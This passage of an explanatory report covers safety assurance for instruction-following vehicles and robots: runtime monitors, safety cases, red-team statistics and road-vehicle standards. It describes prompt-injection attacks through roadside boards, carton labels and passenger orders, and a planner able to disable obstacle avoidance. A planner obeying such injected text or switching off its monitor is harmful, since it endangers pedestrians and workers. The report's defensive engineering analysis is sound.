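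The monitor can use sources that don't interpret text. Radar and laser scanners measure distance, and wheel encoders measure speed. A map can store legal information in advance. Jian and colleagues attached derived driving requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads, so software could look up a turning ban without reading a sign. A sticker that fools a camera is unlikely to fool a radar, although sensor errors are never completely unrelated, because heavy rain can impair several sensors at once.

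A developer can also use the language model only before deployment and leave it out of the running system. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write driving rules as a decision tree, which people can read and correct before a car uses it. They tested it only in a simulator. Such a tree can still be wrong, but a passenger's instructions can't change it.

When a monitor cannot determine whether a plan is safe, it can treat the plan as unsafe. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16, where false alarms had to be very rare, with lift doors, which may reopen needlessly because people can always take the stairs. Similarly, false alarms are more tolerable for a warehouse robot in an open aisle than for a car on a motorway.

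### Authority and time

A monitor can't be relied on if the planner can switch it off. The Go2 robot dog's planner, for example, could turn off obstacle avoidance. People still have good reasons to want an off switch, and F-16 pilots trusted their safety system more because they could disable it. On a machine that takes spoken instructions, the switch should be a physical control that the planner cannot operate.

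The monitor can also crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller run in every control cycle. An attacker who overloads a shared computer might therefore disable both without changing any commands. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the monitor and fallback controller on a separate chip and also checks the main computer for signs of intrusion.

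Speed is a bigger problem for language-model monitors than for formulas. Each RoboGuard check needs one model call of about 4,300 tokens, which is practical before a robot sets off for a new region but not while a car is steering round a cyclist. By contrast, Li and colleagues' monitor takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per step. In a car, the slow check can screen the plan and a fast one can monitor its execution. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), the language model issues each plan with a fallback and conditions for abandoning it, so that faster software can cancel a plan that no longer suits the situation on the road.

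RSS accounts for delay when calculating the safe distance. Its formula allows for the planner accelerating the car during the half-second before the brakes engage, but only at up to 2 m/s². If a hijacked planner could accelerate at 4 m/s², the cars in the example would need a gap of about 30 metres instead of 25.7. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on acceleration that the planner cannot raise.

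### Somewhere safe to fall back to

A car in the fast lane can't safely stop where it is, so if the monitor makes it stop there, an attacker can cause a dangerous stop just by triggering the monitor. Similarly, the F-16 system's requirements prevent it from activating during landing or refuelling. A fallback can also perform better in simulation than it would on a road. Li and colleagues used CARLA's own traffic software as their fallback, and it knows the exact position of every vehicle.

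A monitor can check each command before accepting it by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the position the command would put the car in. It accepts the command only if the manoeuvre ends somewhere the car can stay, such as at rest on the hard shoulder. If the planner proposes overtaking on a stretch with no shoulder and no gap to return to, the monitor rejects the command before the car pulls out. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller, and they demonstrate the approach on simulated groups of F-16s. Engineers can therefore use a more capable fallback, even a neural network.

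With this approach, an attacker can still force a stop but gains less from it. A car that slows in its lane and pulls over delays its passenger, whereas an abrupt halt in traffic could kill them. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver can also take over. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit is a hazard as long as it stays there, so its fallback has to include moving out of the way.

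## Safety cases for machines that take instructions

A developer may combine a planner that refuses some instructions, a monitor that checks its plans and a scanner that stops the machine. Someone else, such as a regulator, insurer or warehouse operator, then has to judge whether the combination is safe enough. A safety case is the document that presents the argument that it is, with claims about the system, the conditions under which they hold and the evidence for each. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case.

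Safety cases are routine for railways and chemical plants. They are harder to write for a machine that takes instructions, because people can word an instruction in endless ways and an attacker will look for the wording the tests missed.

### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its parts. A goal is a claim, such as "the car stops at red lights". A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one. A solution is evidence that directly supports a goal, such as a test report. Context limits a claim, for example to one type of road. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unproven.

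A small safety case for a car that takes spoken instructions might contain the following.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The car does not carry out instructions that are dangerous in the present scene |
| Context | Software version 4.2, on city streets, with spoken instructions from people in the car |
| Context | "Dangerous" means that obeying would cause a collision, take the car off the road or break a traffic rule |
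| Strategy | Argue separately for each driving situation in the hazard analysis |
| Goal 2 (supports goal 1) | When told to turn, the car waits until its path is clear |
| Evidence for goal 2 | Closed-loop simulations of turns ordered while people are crossing |
| Goal 3 (supports goal 1) | When told to change lanes, the car waits until the next lane is clear |
| Evidence for goal 3 | Closed-loop simulations of lane changes ordered while a vehicle is alongside |
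| Assumption | No words from outside the car influence the planner |

By connecting goals 2 and 3 to goal 1, the author claims that they are enough to establish it. They are not, because neither covers an order to speed up at a crossing. The assumption is also doubtful for any car whose model can read signs. The notation makes such gaps easy to find, but using it does not make an argument true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out.

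A reviewer can attach counter-evidence to any part of the diagram and put a cross through whatever that evidence defeats. Under the standard, reviewers should take care to mark the right part. For example, if a test report is accurate but does not support the goal above it, the cross belongs on the line between them.

### RAISE and the case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method for writing safety cases for driving models that take instructions, and applies it to SimLingo, a research VLA.

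RAISE begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment, an established method in the car industry. Engineers list what the system should do, how each function could fail and what would happen in each driving situation if it did. They then rate each dangerous outcome by its severity, its likelihood and how easily somebody could control it. Yu and colleagues list five functions for SimLingo, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations: being at a junction, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

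"Safe events" extend the usual analysis by describing what should happen in each situation when the instruction is safe. Without them, a car that refused every instruction could pass. However, the analysis doesn't rate the risk of failing to follow a safe instruction. That risk can be serious, for example if a passenger notices smoke under the bonnet and the car refuses to pull over.

The analysis provides input to two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Each is a template with blanks for the details of a particular system. The engineer fills them in, divides the goals into parts small enough to test, and looks for evidence in the system's documents.

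In the finished safety case, the top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The context is SimLingo running in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Two of the subgoals are that it rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones.

Making acceptance a separate goal is the most useful part of RAISE. Its main weakness is that the nine situations describe only what the car is doing, not who or what gave the instruction, such as a passenger or a poster. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial wording to future work. "Sufficiently safe" also needs a number or some other test before anyone can show the claim is false.

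### Which goals lose their support

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on both ordinary instructions and ones that people should never give a real car. For each recorded scene, software worked out several alternative movements, such as speeding up, driving onto the pavement or heading for a traffic cone, and labelled each as safe or unsafe. The model should reject unsafe requests unless a flag in the prompt is on. With the flag on, it should produce the requested movement however dangerous it is, so that researchers can measure whether words affect its driving.

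With the flag on, SimLingo followed 73% of instructions in an open-loop test, compared with about a quarter for a version without this training. The result shows that instructions affect the path the model proposes. It can't support the goal of rejecting dangerous instructions, because the test counted proposing a path toward the cone on request as a success. It only weakly supports the goal of accepting safe instructions, because the safety case specifies closed-loop driving. A reviewer should therefore accept the test result but put a cross on the line connecting it to each goal.

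Xie and colleagues also ran their closed-loop tests in CARLA, so a defender of the safety case can't dismiss them as outside its context. SimLingo completed no lane changes on empty roads in those tests, so the acceptance goal fails for lane changes.

*Language2Drive* further weakens the case for the acceptance goal. SimLingo completed 30 of 384 requests in CARLA, although many, such as parking in a numbered space, were harder than a turn or a lane change. At one junction it turned left safely when told "Turn left at this intersection", but failed the safety check on two other wordings of the request. Each wording had only one run, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

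The rejection goal also loses its support, but the evidence is less direct. On the routes where Xie and colleagues gave instructions that conflicted with the scene, SimLingo succeeded 38% of the time even when told to be safe, compared with the roughly 67% that Renz and colleagues measured on the standard benchmark. Some of that fall probably comes from SimLingo's trouble with language, because on the standard routes it received waypoints or fixed commands. The 20-point fall in its driving score on the 15 routes with always-dangerous instructions is stronger evidence, because SimLingo drove those routes with and without the instructions.

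The wording of the rejection goal also matters. SimLingo carried out none of the six unsafe requests in *Language2Drive*, but it did not behave safely in any of those cases either. It therefore met the goal "rejects dangerous instructions", taken literally, in all six cases, but never met the goal that protects people, "responds safely to dangerous instructions".

Without these two goals, the argument does not support the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, even in a simulator. The argument also needs a separate goal for the flag, because Xie and colleagues found that the wrong setting makes collisions far more common. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode". If somebody could change a model's mode by speaking to it, the developer has to prove that assumption.

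### Why attack testing differs from reliability testing

Suppose testers give a car 300 dangerous instructions and it responds safely to all of them. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

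This is a sound way to measure reliability if the 300 instructions are a fair sample of what careless passengers will say. The result then describes the average risk from such passengers.

Attackers can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for a rare mistake, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can spend a few hours trying.

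Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a dangerous order, and the car always refuses 995 and always obeys the other five, for an average failure rate of 0.5%. A test of 300 of these wordings, chosen at random, would miss all five about 17% of the time, and the car would pass. An attacker who finds one of the five, or reads about it online, will succeed every time, against every car with the same software. Hardware failures are seldom shared in this way, since a worn relay in one robot doesn't make the relays in other robots fail.

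Uneven failures can also help the defender. Most of the Gemini planner's refusals did not change, whichever object Lin and colleagues added to the picture, so an attacker who needs one particular action might never find a way to cause it.

An attack test is better for measuring how much effort a certain kind of attacker needs. A useful result might be that two testers who knew the planner's prompt and could see its answers made 5,000 attempts over ten days without causing a dangerous turn. That result applies only to those testers and the methods they used. A larger team might succeed, or the same team might succeed with a method published a year later, so the evidence becomes weaker over time even if the car doesn't change.

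### Evidence that can carry the argument

Red-team testers, who try to break the system on purpose, should therefore state who the attacker is, what the attacker can see, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success. The tests of RoboGuard showed that the attacker's access affects the results. Testers should also know which defences are in use, because a determined attacker could find out.

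Software can search for dangerous situations faster than people can. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SLaFE, a tool that searches for situations in which driving software breaks traffic law. A language model turns the text of a law into a list of conditions, such as a red light with the car behind the stop line. The tool builds a simulated scene that meets these conditions, then changes it repeatedly by adding vehicles or altering how they move. It favours scenes in which a large share of the car's possible next positions would break the law. It also reuses promising scenes for similar laws.

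SLaFE made Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, break all ten of the laws tested, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per law. The best earlier tool found violations of nine. When Liu and colleagues stopped SLaFE from sharing scenes between laws, it also found violations of nine, and the average rose to 8.6 minutes per law.

These violations vary in importance, since four of the ten laws only restrict where a car may park. The search also works by removing the car's lawful options, so an engineer has to check that at least one remained before treating the violation as a fault in the car. Apollo was not following spoken instructions in these tests, but a similar search for a car that follows them could vary an instruction's wording and timing along with the traffic.

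A violation found in this way is strong counter-evidence if the car had a lawful alternative. A search that finds nothing is convincing only if the tool has been shown to find faults. Engineers can test the tool by planting a few faults in the software or by running it on an old version with known faults.

Closed-loop simulation can supply thousands of runs. The most informative are paired runs, with and without the dangerous instruction, which keep ordinary driving errors from being counted as successful attacks. Track tests supply far fewer runs, and fifty without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. The main purpose of track tests is to check the simulator, for example by comparing its braking distances and camera images with real ones, or by finding out whether the microphone picks up a shout through an open window.

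After launch, the developer can record every time the system refuses an instruction, a monitor takes over or a driver intervenes. The safety case should state in advance which events would lead the developer to withdraw a claim. One confirmed case of a sign diverting a car might be enough to suspend the goal that covers signs. A lack of reports is weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody has tried an attack yet, and a diverted trip can look like an ordinary change of plan.

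The context should name the software version, as in the small case above. An updated version then falls outside the context, so the old test results no longer support the goals. The developer should rerun the old attacks and also search for new ones, because the updated model may have learned to refuse only the exact wording of the old ones.

### Assuring the model and the whole system

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe how to collect evidence about a machine-learning component as engineers develop it. In six stages, engineers define what the component does in the larger system, set its safety requirements, examine the training data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. The process produces 34 items of safety evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an automatic braking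 system that detects pedestrians.

Examining SimLingo's data in this way would raise the question of whether its safety labels are correct. The software that labelled movements as safe or unsafe assumed that other vehicles would keep to their recorded paths whatever SimLingo did. A real driver might brake to let it in, or swerve into the gap it was aiming for. Some of the labels from which the model learned when to refuse may therefore be wrong.

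According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is for models built by offline supervised learning, meaning they are trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. A pedestrian detector fits that description, but a planner such as Alpamayo 1.5 fits it less well because its training also included reinforcement learning. Planners also usually start from a general model trained on far more text and images than a carmaker could examine. AMLAS is therefore more useful for the camera-based parts of a runtime monitor than for the planner the monitor checks.

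System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the whole system. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which people and components control which others. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for the possible causes of each dangerous case.

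If a warehouse robot mutes its protective field while docking, the command "go to dock 3" is dangerous when somebody is standing at the dock. The planner might give this command because a worker made a mistake, a label on a carton misled it, or another robot passed on a false message. An attacker might also have altered the command on the network. In most of these cases every component works as designed, so an analysis that covers only the effects of failed functions could miss them. RAISE lets engineers choose the method of hazard analysis, so they could use STPA with RAISE's argument patterns.

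STPA also gives safety and security engineers a shared list of causes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group distinguishes a safety case, which argues that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, from a security case, which justifies its security properties. The two cases have to connect wherever the safety argument assumes something an attacker could change. In the small case above, the assumption that no outside words influence the planner should become a goal, and the security engineers should supply the evidence for it.

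Safety and security can also conflict. A login that protects keep-out zones from intruders may delay a rescue, and an urgent security patch creates a software version that nobody has tested for safety. One person or team therefore needs to be responsible for the joint argument.

Multiplying the planner's attack success rate by the scanner's failure rate is a valid way to combine the evidence only if the two are unrelated. An attacker can relate them, for example by ordering the robot to dock, because docking mutes the scanner's field. It is better to argue, wherever possible, that a harm cannot happen whatever the planner commands. Attack success rates, and the tests that measure them, are then needed only for the remaining harms.

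### A combined case for a warehouse robot

A safety case for a pallet robot that takes typed and spoken jobs might have the top goal that the robot is acceptably safe in one hall, even if somebody tries to misdirect it. The context gives the software version, the maximum load, a top speed of 1.5 m/s and the fact that the robot has no arm. The strategy is to address each harm from the STPA in turn, assuming that the planner may send any command its interface allows. A full case would also cover harms such as blocked fire exits and falling loads.

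| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. In open aisles, the robot stops before hitting a person standing in its path | The scanner's rated failure rate, stopping tests at full load, and a review showing that the planner cannot change the protective field or the speed measurement |
| B. Nobody is at a dock while the field is muted | A gate that must be shut before the safety controller mutes the field, and tests of its switch |
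| C. The robot stays out of aisles closed for repair | Physical barriers, and tests showing that they stop a loaded robot at top speed |
| D. The robot delivers solvents only to the fireproof store | Software that compares each destination with the order record, and a red-team test |
| E. Only authorised supervisors can change order records | A security test by people who know the system's design and have an ordinary worker's login |

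Goals A, B and C hold even if an attacker controls the planner completely. D is a safety goal, but it depends on E, because the wrong store would pass the comparison if somebody had altered the order record.

Suppose the red team for goal D has ten days, knows the planner's prompt and can write on labels and job notes. It finds a note that makes the planner choose the wrong store 40 times, and the comparison software blocks all 40 attempts. This does not disprove goal D, but 40 attempts with the same note are little more informative than one. The team should spend the rest of its time looking for ways to get past the comparison.

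Months later, a worker finds a drum of solvent beside the packing tables. The software had approved the correct store when the job began, but the planner read a label on the way and changed the drop-off point. This defeats goal D but not the other four goals. The operator can stop solvent deliveries and keep the robot working on other jobs while engineers add a second check of the drop-off point, made just before unloading.

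## Standards and law for road vehicles

A robotaxi approaches a pedestrian crossing with two people on it. Someone has put up a printed roadside sign with an instruction to keep going, much like the signs in CHAI, and the model that plans the taxi's manoeuvres follows it. In another version, there is no sign, but the passenger says "keep going". In both cases, the taxi enters the occupied crossing even though every component has worked as designed.

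Several current road-vehicle standards partly cover adversarial instructions to a language model, though none was written with them in mind. The current editions of the three main engineering standards predate the term "prompt injection", which was coined in September 2022. Which standard applies depends largely on who produced the words the model receives and why, and the car cannot determine either.

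### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition, its second, in 2018. Engineers combine the three hazard ratings that RAISE also uses (severity, likelihood and controllability) into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Entering an occupied crossing can kill someone, and cars approach crossings often. Nobody on board a robotaxi can brake, so its safety level would be D. In a Level 2 car, the safety level might drop to C if engineers judged that most drivers would brake in time.

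At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. This target is useful for the brakes and the computer that runs the planner, but it doesn't limit how often a working planner obeys a board. ISO 26262 controls software faults mainly by checking designs and code against written requirements. Obeying the board could be called a software fault, since it breaks a requirement to give way to pedestrians, but no line of code contains the decision to obey.

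ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or performance too poor for the situation. A planner that mistakes an advertisement for an instruction has a functional insufficiency. The advertisement is a triggering condition, the standard's term for anything in the scene that exposes the insufficiency.

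ISO 21448 has separate clauses on triggering conditions for planning algorithms and for sensors, and another on foreseeable misuse. For each condition, the developer estimates whether the car's response is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer can change the system, restrict the function, hand authority to somebody else or address the misuse. For spoken orders to proceed near crossings, that could mean retraining the planner, disabling such orders there, or having the driver take over if the car has one.

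ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, which would include a passenger saying "keep going" while looking at a phone. It does not cover cybersecurity threats or "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It therefore probably does not cover a passenger who gives the same order to frighten people on a crossing.

Even without those exclusions, a method designed for ordinary traffic would suit attacks badly, because the risk from a triggering condition depends on how often it occurs, which an attacker can change. Suppose text resembling an order to proceed stands beside one crossing in a million, and a planner follows it four times out of five. Averaged over all crossings, the planner would go wrong less than once in a million approaches, which a developer might accept. An attacker who puts a board with such text beside a busy school crossing raises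 the rate there to four in five.

### Whether a printed board counts as a cyberattack

If the board is a cybersecurity threat, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which is still in its first edition. The standard defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". A threat scenario is a potential cause of harm that works by compromising a cybersecurity property of an asset, which is any object that has value or contributes to value.

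Putting up the board is deliberate, and an injured pedestrian counts as harm. It is less clear that the board compromises any of the cybersecurity properties the standard lists, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The board reveals no secrets, the camera records it accurately, and nothing stops working. The analysis applies if the manufacturer has listed the planner's decision to give way as an asset, because the board compromises the integrity of that decision, but not if the manufacturer has listed only the camera images, whose integrity is intact.

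The definitions allow the wider reading because the list of properties is open-ended and a "weakness" can be any characteristic that leads to undesirable behaviour, including a missing requirement. But a manufacturer could follow every step of the standard without listing the asset that brings the board into the analysis.

Once the analysis includes the board, security engineers rate how easy the attack is and how much harm it could do. Making a plain board takes little money or skill, but searching for the most effective wording, as in CHAI, takes more of both. The engineers then set a goal, choose protective measures and test them, partly by imitating real attacks. They also write a cybersecurity case, which argues with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer can retain a risk if it justifies doing so, and ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe any particular technology.

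The standard covers series-production vehicles and their service parts, but not prototypes. It also excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, though manufacturers may take them into account. If the taxi sends its camera images to a language model in a data centre, the standard does not cover the model that follows the instruction on the board. ISO 21448 partly fills this gap because it includes communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions.

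### What falls between the standards

A printed board can be a cyberattack and expose a limitation of the model at the same time. "Misuse" describes it poorly, because the person who puts up the board isn't using the car. The table shows that the applicable standard depends on who speaks or writes the instruction, even though the car behaves the same way in each case. ISO 26262 is not in the table because none of these cases involves a malfunction in the usual sense.

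| Version of the event | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement happens to read like an order to drive on | In scope, as a limitation of the system | Outside the attack analysis, since nobody intends harm |
| A stranger puts up a board to send cars into the crossing | Out of scope if the board is a cybersecurity threat | In scope if the manufacturer lists the planner's decision as an asset |
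| A passenger who has not noticed the people says "keep going" | In scope, as foreseeable misuse | Outside the attack analysis |
| A passenger says "keep going" to frighten the people | Probably out of scope, as feature abuse | Doubtful, since an authorised user is giving a command through the intended channel |

Standards and law cover malicious passengers least. Safety engineers can class a passenger's harmful order as abuse, and security engineers can point out that nobody has broken into the system, so both can treat it as outside their scope. The robotaxi company arguably shares the blame for such an order, because it decides which orders its cars accept, and pedestrians have no say in that decision. The case for blaming only the person in the car is stronger when that person is steering.

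Safety and security teams can each leave the stranger's board to the other, the safety team because it is an attack and the security team because the model misjudged an accurate image. ISO/SAE 21434 partly addresses this by requiring a company to identify disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, such as functional safety, and to maintain communication between them. Its examples include exchanging lists of threats and hazards, and resolving security requirements that conflict with safety requirements.

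It is better to classify the event by the weakness than by the person's motive. The safety and security analyses would then both include "The planner treats text in the scene as permission to enter a crossing." The safety team would estimate how often ordinary text causes the error, and the security team would find out how easily somebody can cause it on purpose. A single repair, such as a separate check that blocks any movement into an occupied crossing, might satisfy both teams.

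### Standards for AI and for driverless cars

Three newer documents come closer to covering adversarial instructions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by the output of an AI component, systematic errors or random hardware errors. Intention matters much less here than in the older standards, because an output of "proceed" at an occupied crossing is inadequate no matter who wrote the sign that prompted it. The developer has to connect safety-related properties of the AI system to a claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

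The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a form ISO uses for material it expects to develop further, and ISO has already marked this one for revision. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It therefore gives a developer a structure for the argument but little help in deciding, for example, how many wordings of an order to test. It covers a car's interactions with AI outside the vehicle but not the development of that AI, so a model in a data centre is again only partly covered.

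ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers the whole driving system, from design to monitoring after launch. ISO published it in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December. It applies to Level 3 and Level 4 features, so it covers the robotaxi but not the spoken commands in Li Auto's and XPeng's Level 2 cars. It only outlines cybersecurity considerations, and it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

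UL 4600, the safety-case standard, reached its third edition in 2023. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes are useful because the developer has to address each relevant item or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then reviews the argument. For the taxi, the developer would need to state what happens when words contradict the scene and support that claim with evidence. UL 4600 is meant for products that operate without human supervision, which again leaves out Level 2 cars. It does not define how much risk is acceptable, and it leaves detailed security engineering to other standards.

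None of these documents is law by itself. ISO describes ISO/SAE 21434 as "not legally mandatory" but increasingly required in practice, because manufacturers use it to show that they comply with UN rules.

### UN rules already in force

The UN's vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement. These countries include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China. A manufacturer must get each type of vehicle approved before selling it, and the other countries then recognise that approval. The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to this system.

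UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity and then examines the vehicle type. The manufacturer must assess the threats listed in an annex, which are mostly attacks on networks, software updates, data and connections. It must also assess any other relevant risk, a category broad enough to include a printed sign bearing adversarial instructions. The manufacturer must test its protective measures and report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks it has observed.

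Authorities could easily reach different conclusions about boards displaying adversarial instructions, and the differences matter because one approval gives access to many markets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, an authority must share the cybersecurity information with its counterparts at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and they have 14 days to comment. One sceptical authority could use the comment period to ask how a car with a language-model planner treats text in the street.

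Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must record which software each car runs and assess whether an update affects approved systems or safe operation. Replacing the planning model could clearly have such an effect, so the regulation gives the authority grounds to ask for new evidence. However, it does not require the manufacturer to repeat old attacks on the new model or look for new ones.

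Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself until it prompts the driver to take over. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, so a car within its approved conditions should never encounter a crossing with people on it. An adversarial sign could still cause a needless stop. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) groups Regulation 157 with driver-assistance rules, but the systems it covers are Level 3, because the driver may stop watching the road. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which depend on an attentive driver to correct their mistakes.

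### The new UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first worldwide rules for cars that drive themselves (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The binding version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The agreement has 62 member countries, so 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would stop it. That looks unlikely, because more than half of the 62 took part in the June vote and all that did voted in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

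The regulation covers Level 3 and above. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, operate a safety management system, submit a safety case for review, and monitor its cars after sale. According to Inside Global Tech, the car must also avoid collisions, obey traffic law and have protection against foreseeable misuse. Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

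A careful human driver would not drive into two people because of an instruction on a board, so the taxi may not either. The regulation is much less definite about how the manufacturer should prove that the taxi would not do so. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a careful driver would do, without presuming that any approach is better than another.

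Much therefore depends on whether a misleading board is reasonably foreseeable. Before 2025, a manufacturer could have argued that it was not, but that is now hard to sustain because researchers have since published several studies of such signs and CHAI received coverage outside the field. An assessor who knows this work can ask for closed-loop tests with text beside a crossing, but one who doesn't may accept a safety case that doesn't cover text, and the resulting approval will be valid in every country that applies the regulation.

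Professor Siddartha Khastgir describes the new global rules for automated vehicles as technology-neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). This is useful because the requirement not to hit pedestrians applies as fully to a language-model planner as to one with hand-written rules. But the global rules therefore do not single out a weakness that only some planners have.

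The rules may also miss attacks that only change where the car goes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the driving task covered by the regulation does not include choosing a destination or route. A car that follows a false instruction and takes its passenger down the wrong street could therefore still comply if it handles every junction safely. This was the main effect of misleading instructions in ICR-Drive.

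Regulators are already preparing amendments, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would suit an attack that works on every car with the same software, because photographs of a board that has worked can spread within hours.

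### China

The June vote also created a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement whose parties include China and the United States. The regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law.

China is preparing a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The drafting is complete and the standard was in the approval procedure in June 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It adds clearer minimum requirements for each level of automation and standardised test scenarios. Standardised scenarios make results easier to compare than the UN's flexible safety case does, and they could include a misleading board. However, developers can train for a published test, and an attacker will choose something that isn't in it.

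Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) adds that the Chinese standards will strengthen user training and information to help prevent "misuse and abuse". Including abuse would go further than ISO 21448. Training might discourage a passenger from shouting orders for fun, but it reaches only the car's users, so it cannot affect a stranger who shows the car a board printed with instructions.

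The rules on driver assistance matter more for the cars people now own. 王 reports that over 60% of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, proposed to take effect in 2027. It would require the car to check that the driver is paying attention. This helps if the car follows a bad instruction slowly enough for the driver to react. At ordinary city speeds, a driver who trusts the system may brake too late to stop before a crossing.

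China also has mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496), which have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, the cybersecurity standard combines an examination of the manufacturer's processes with technical tests. The tests concentrate on communications, updates and data, so it is again unclear whether a board in the street displaying adversarial instructions counts as an attack.

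### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, collects crash reports and oversees recalls, while the states make traffic law. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The UN vote did not change that. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country uses its own procedure to incorporate a UN text of this kind, in whole or in part, and notifies the UN if it decides it cannot.

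NHTSA's rulemaking in 2026 has mostly concerned equipment. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) would exempt driverless cars without manual controls from having to display the selected gear. Other proposals cover windscreen wipers, tyre labels and brakes. These changes would make it easier to sell a robotaxi without a steering wheel but do not address how it drives. Just Auto reports that NHTSA is also developing performance rules for automated vehicles in real operating conditions.

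Voluntary guidance may arrive sooner than rules. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on possible chapters of this guidance, covering safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, work zones and compliance with different states' laws. The work-zone chapter would be a natural place to explain how a car should treat temporary signs and road workers' orders.

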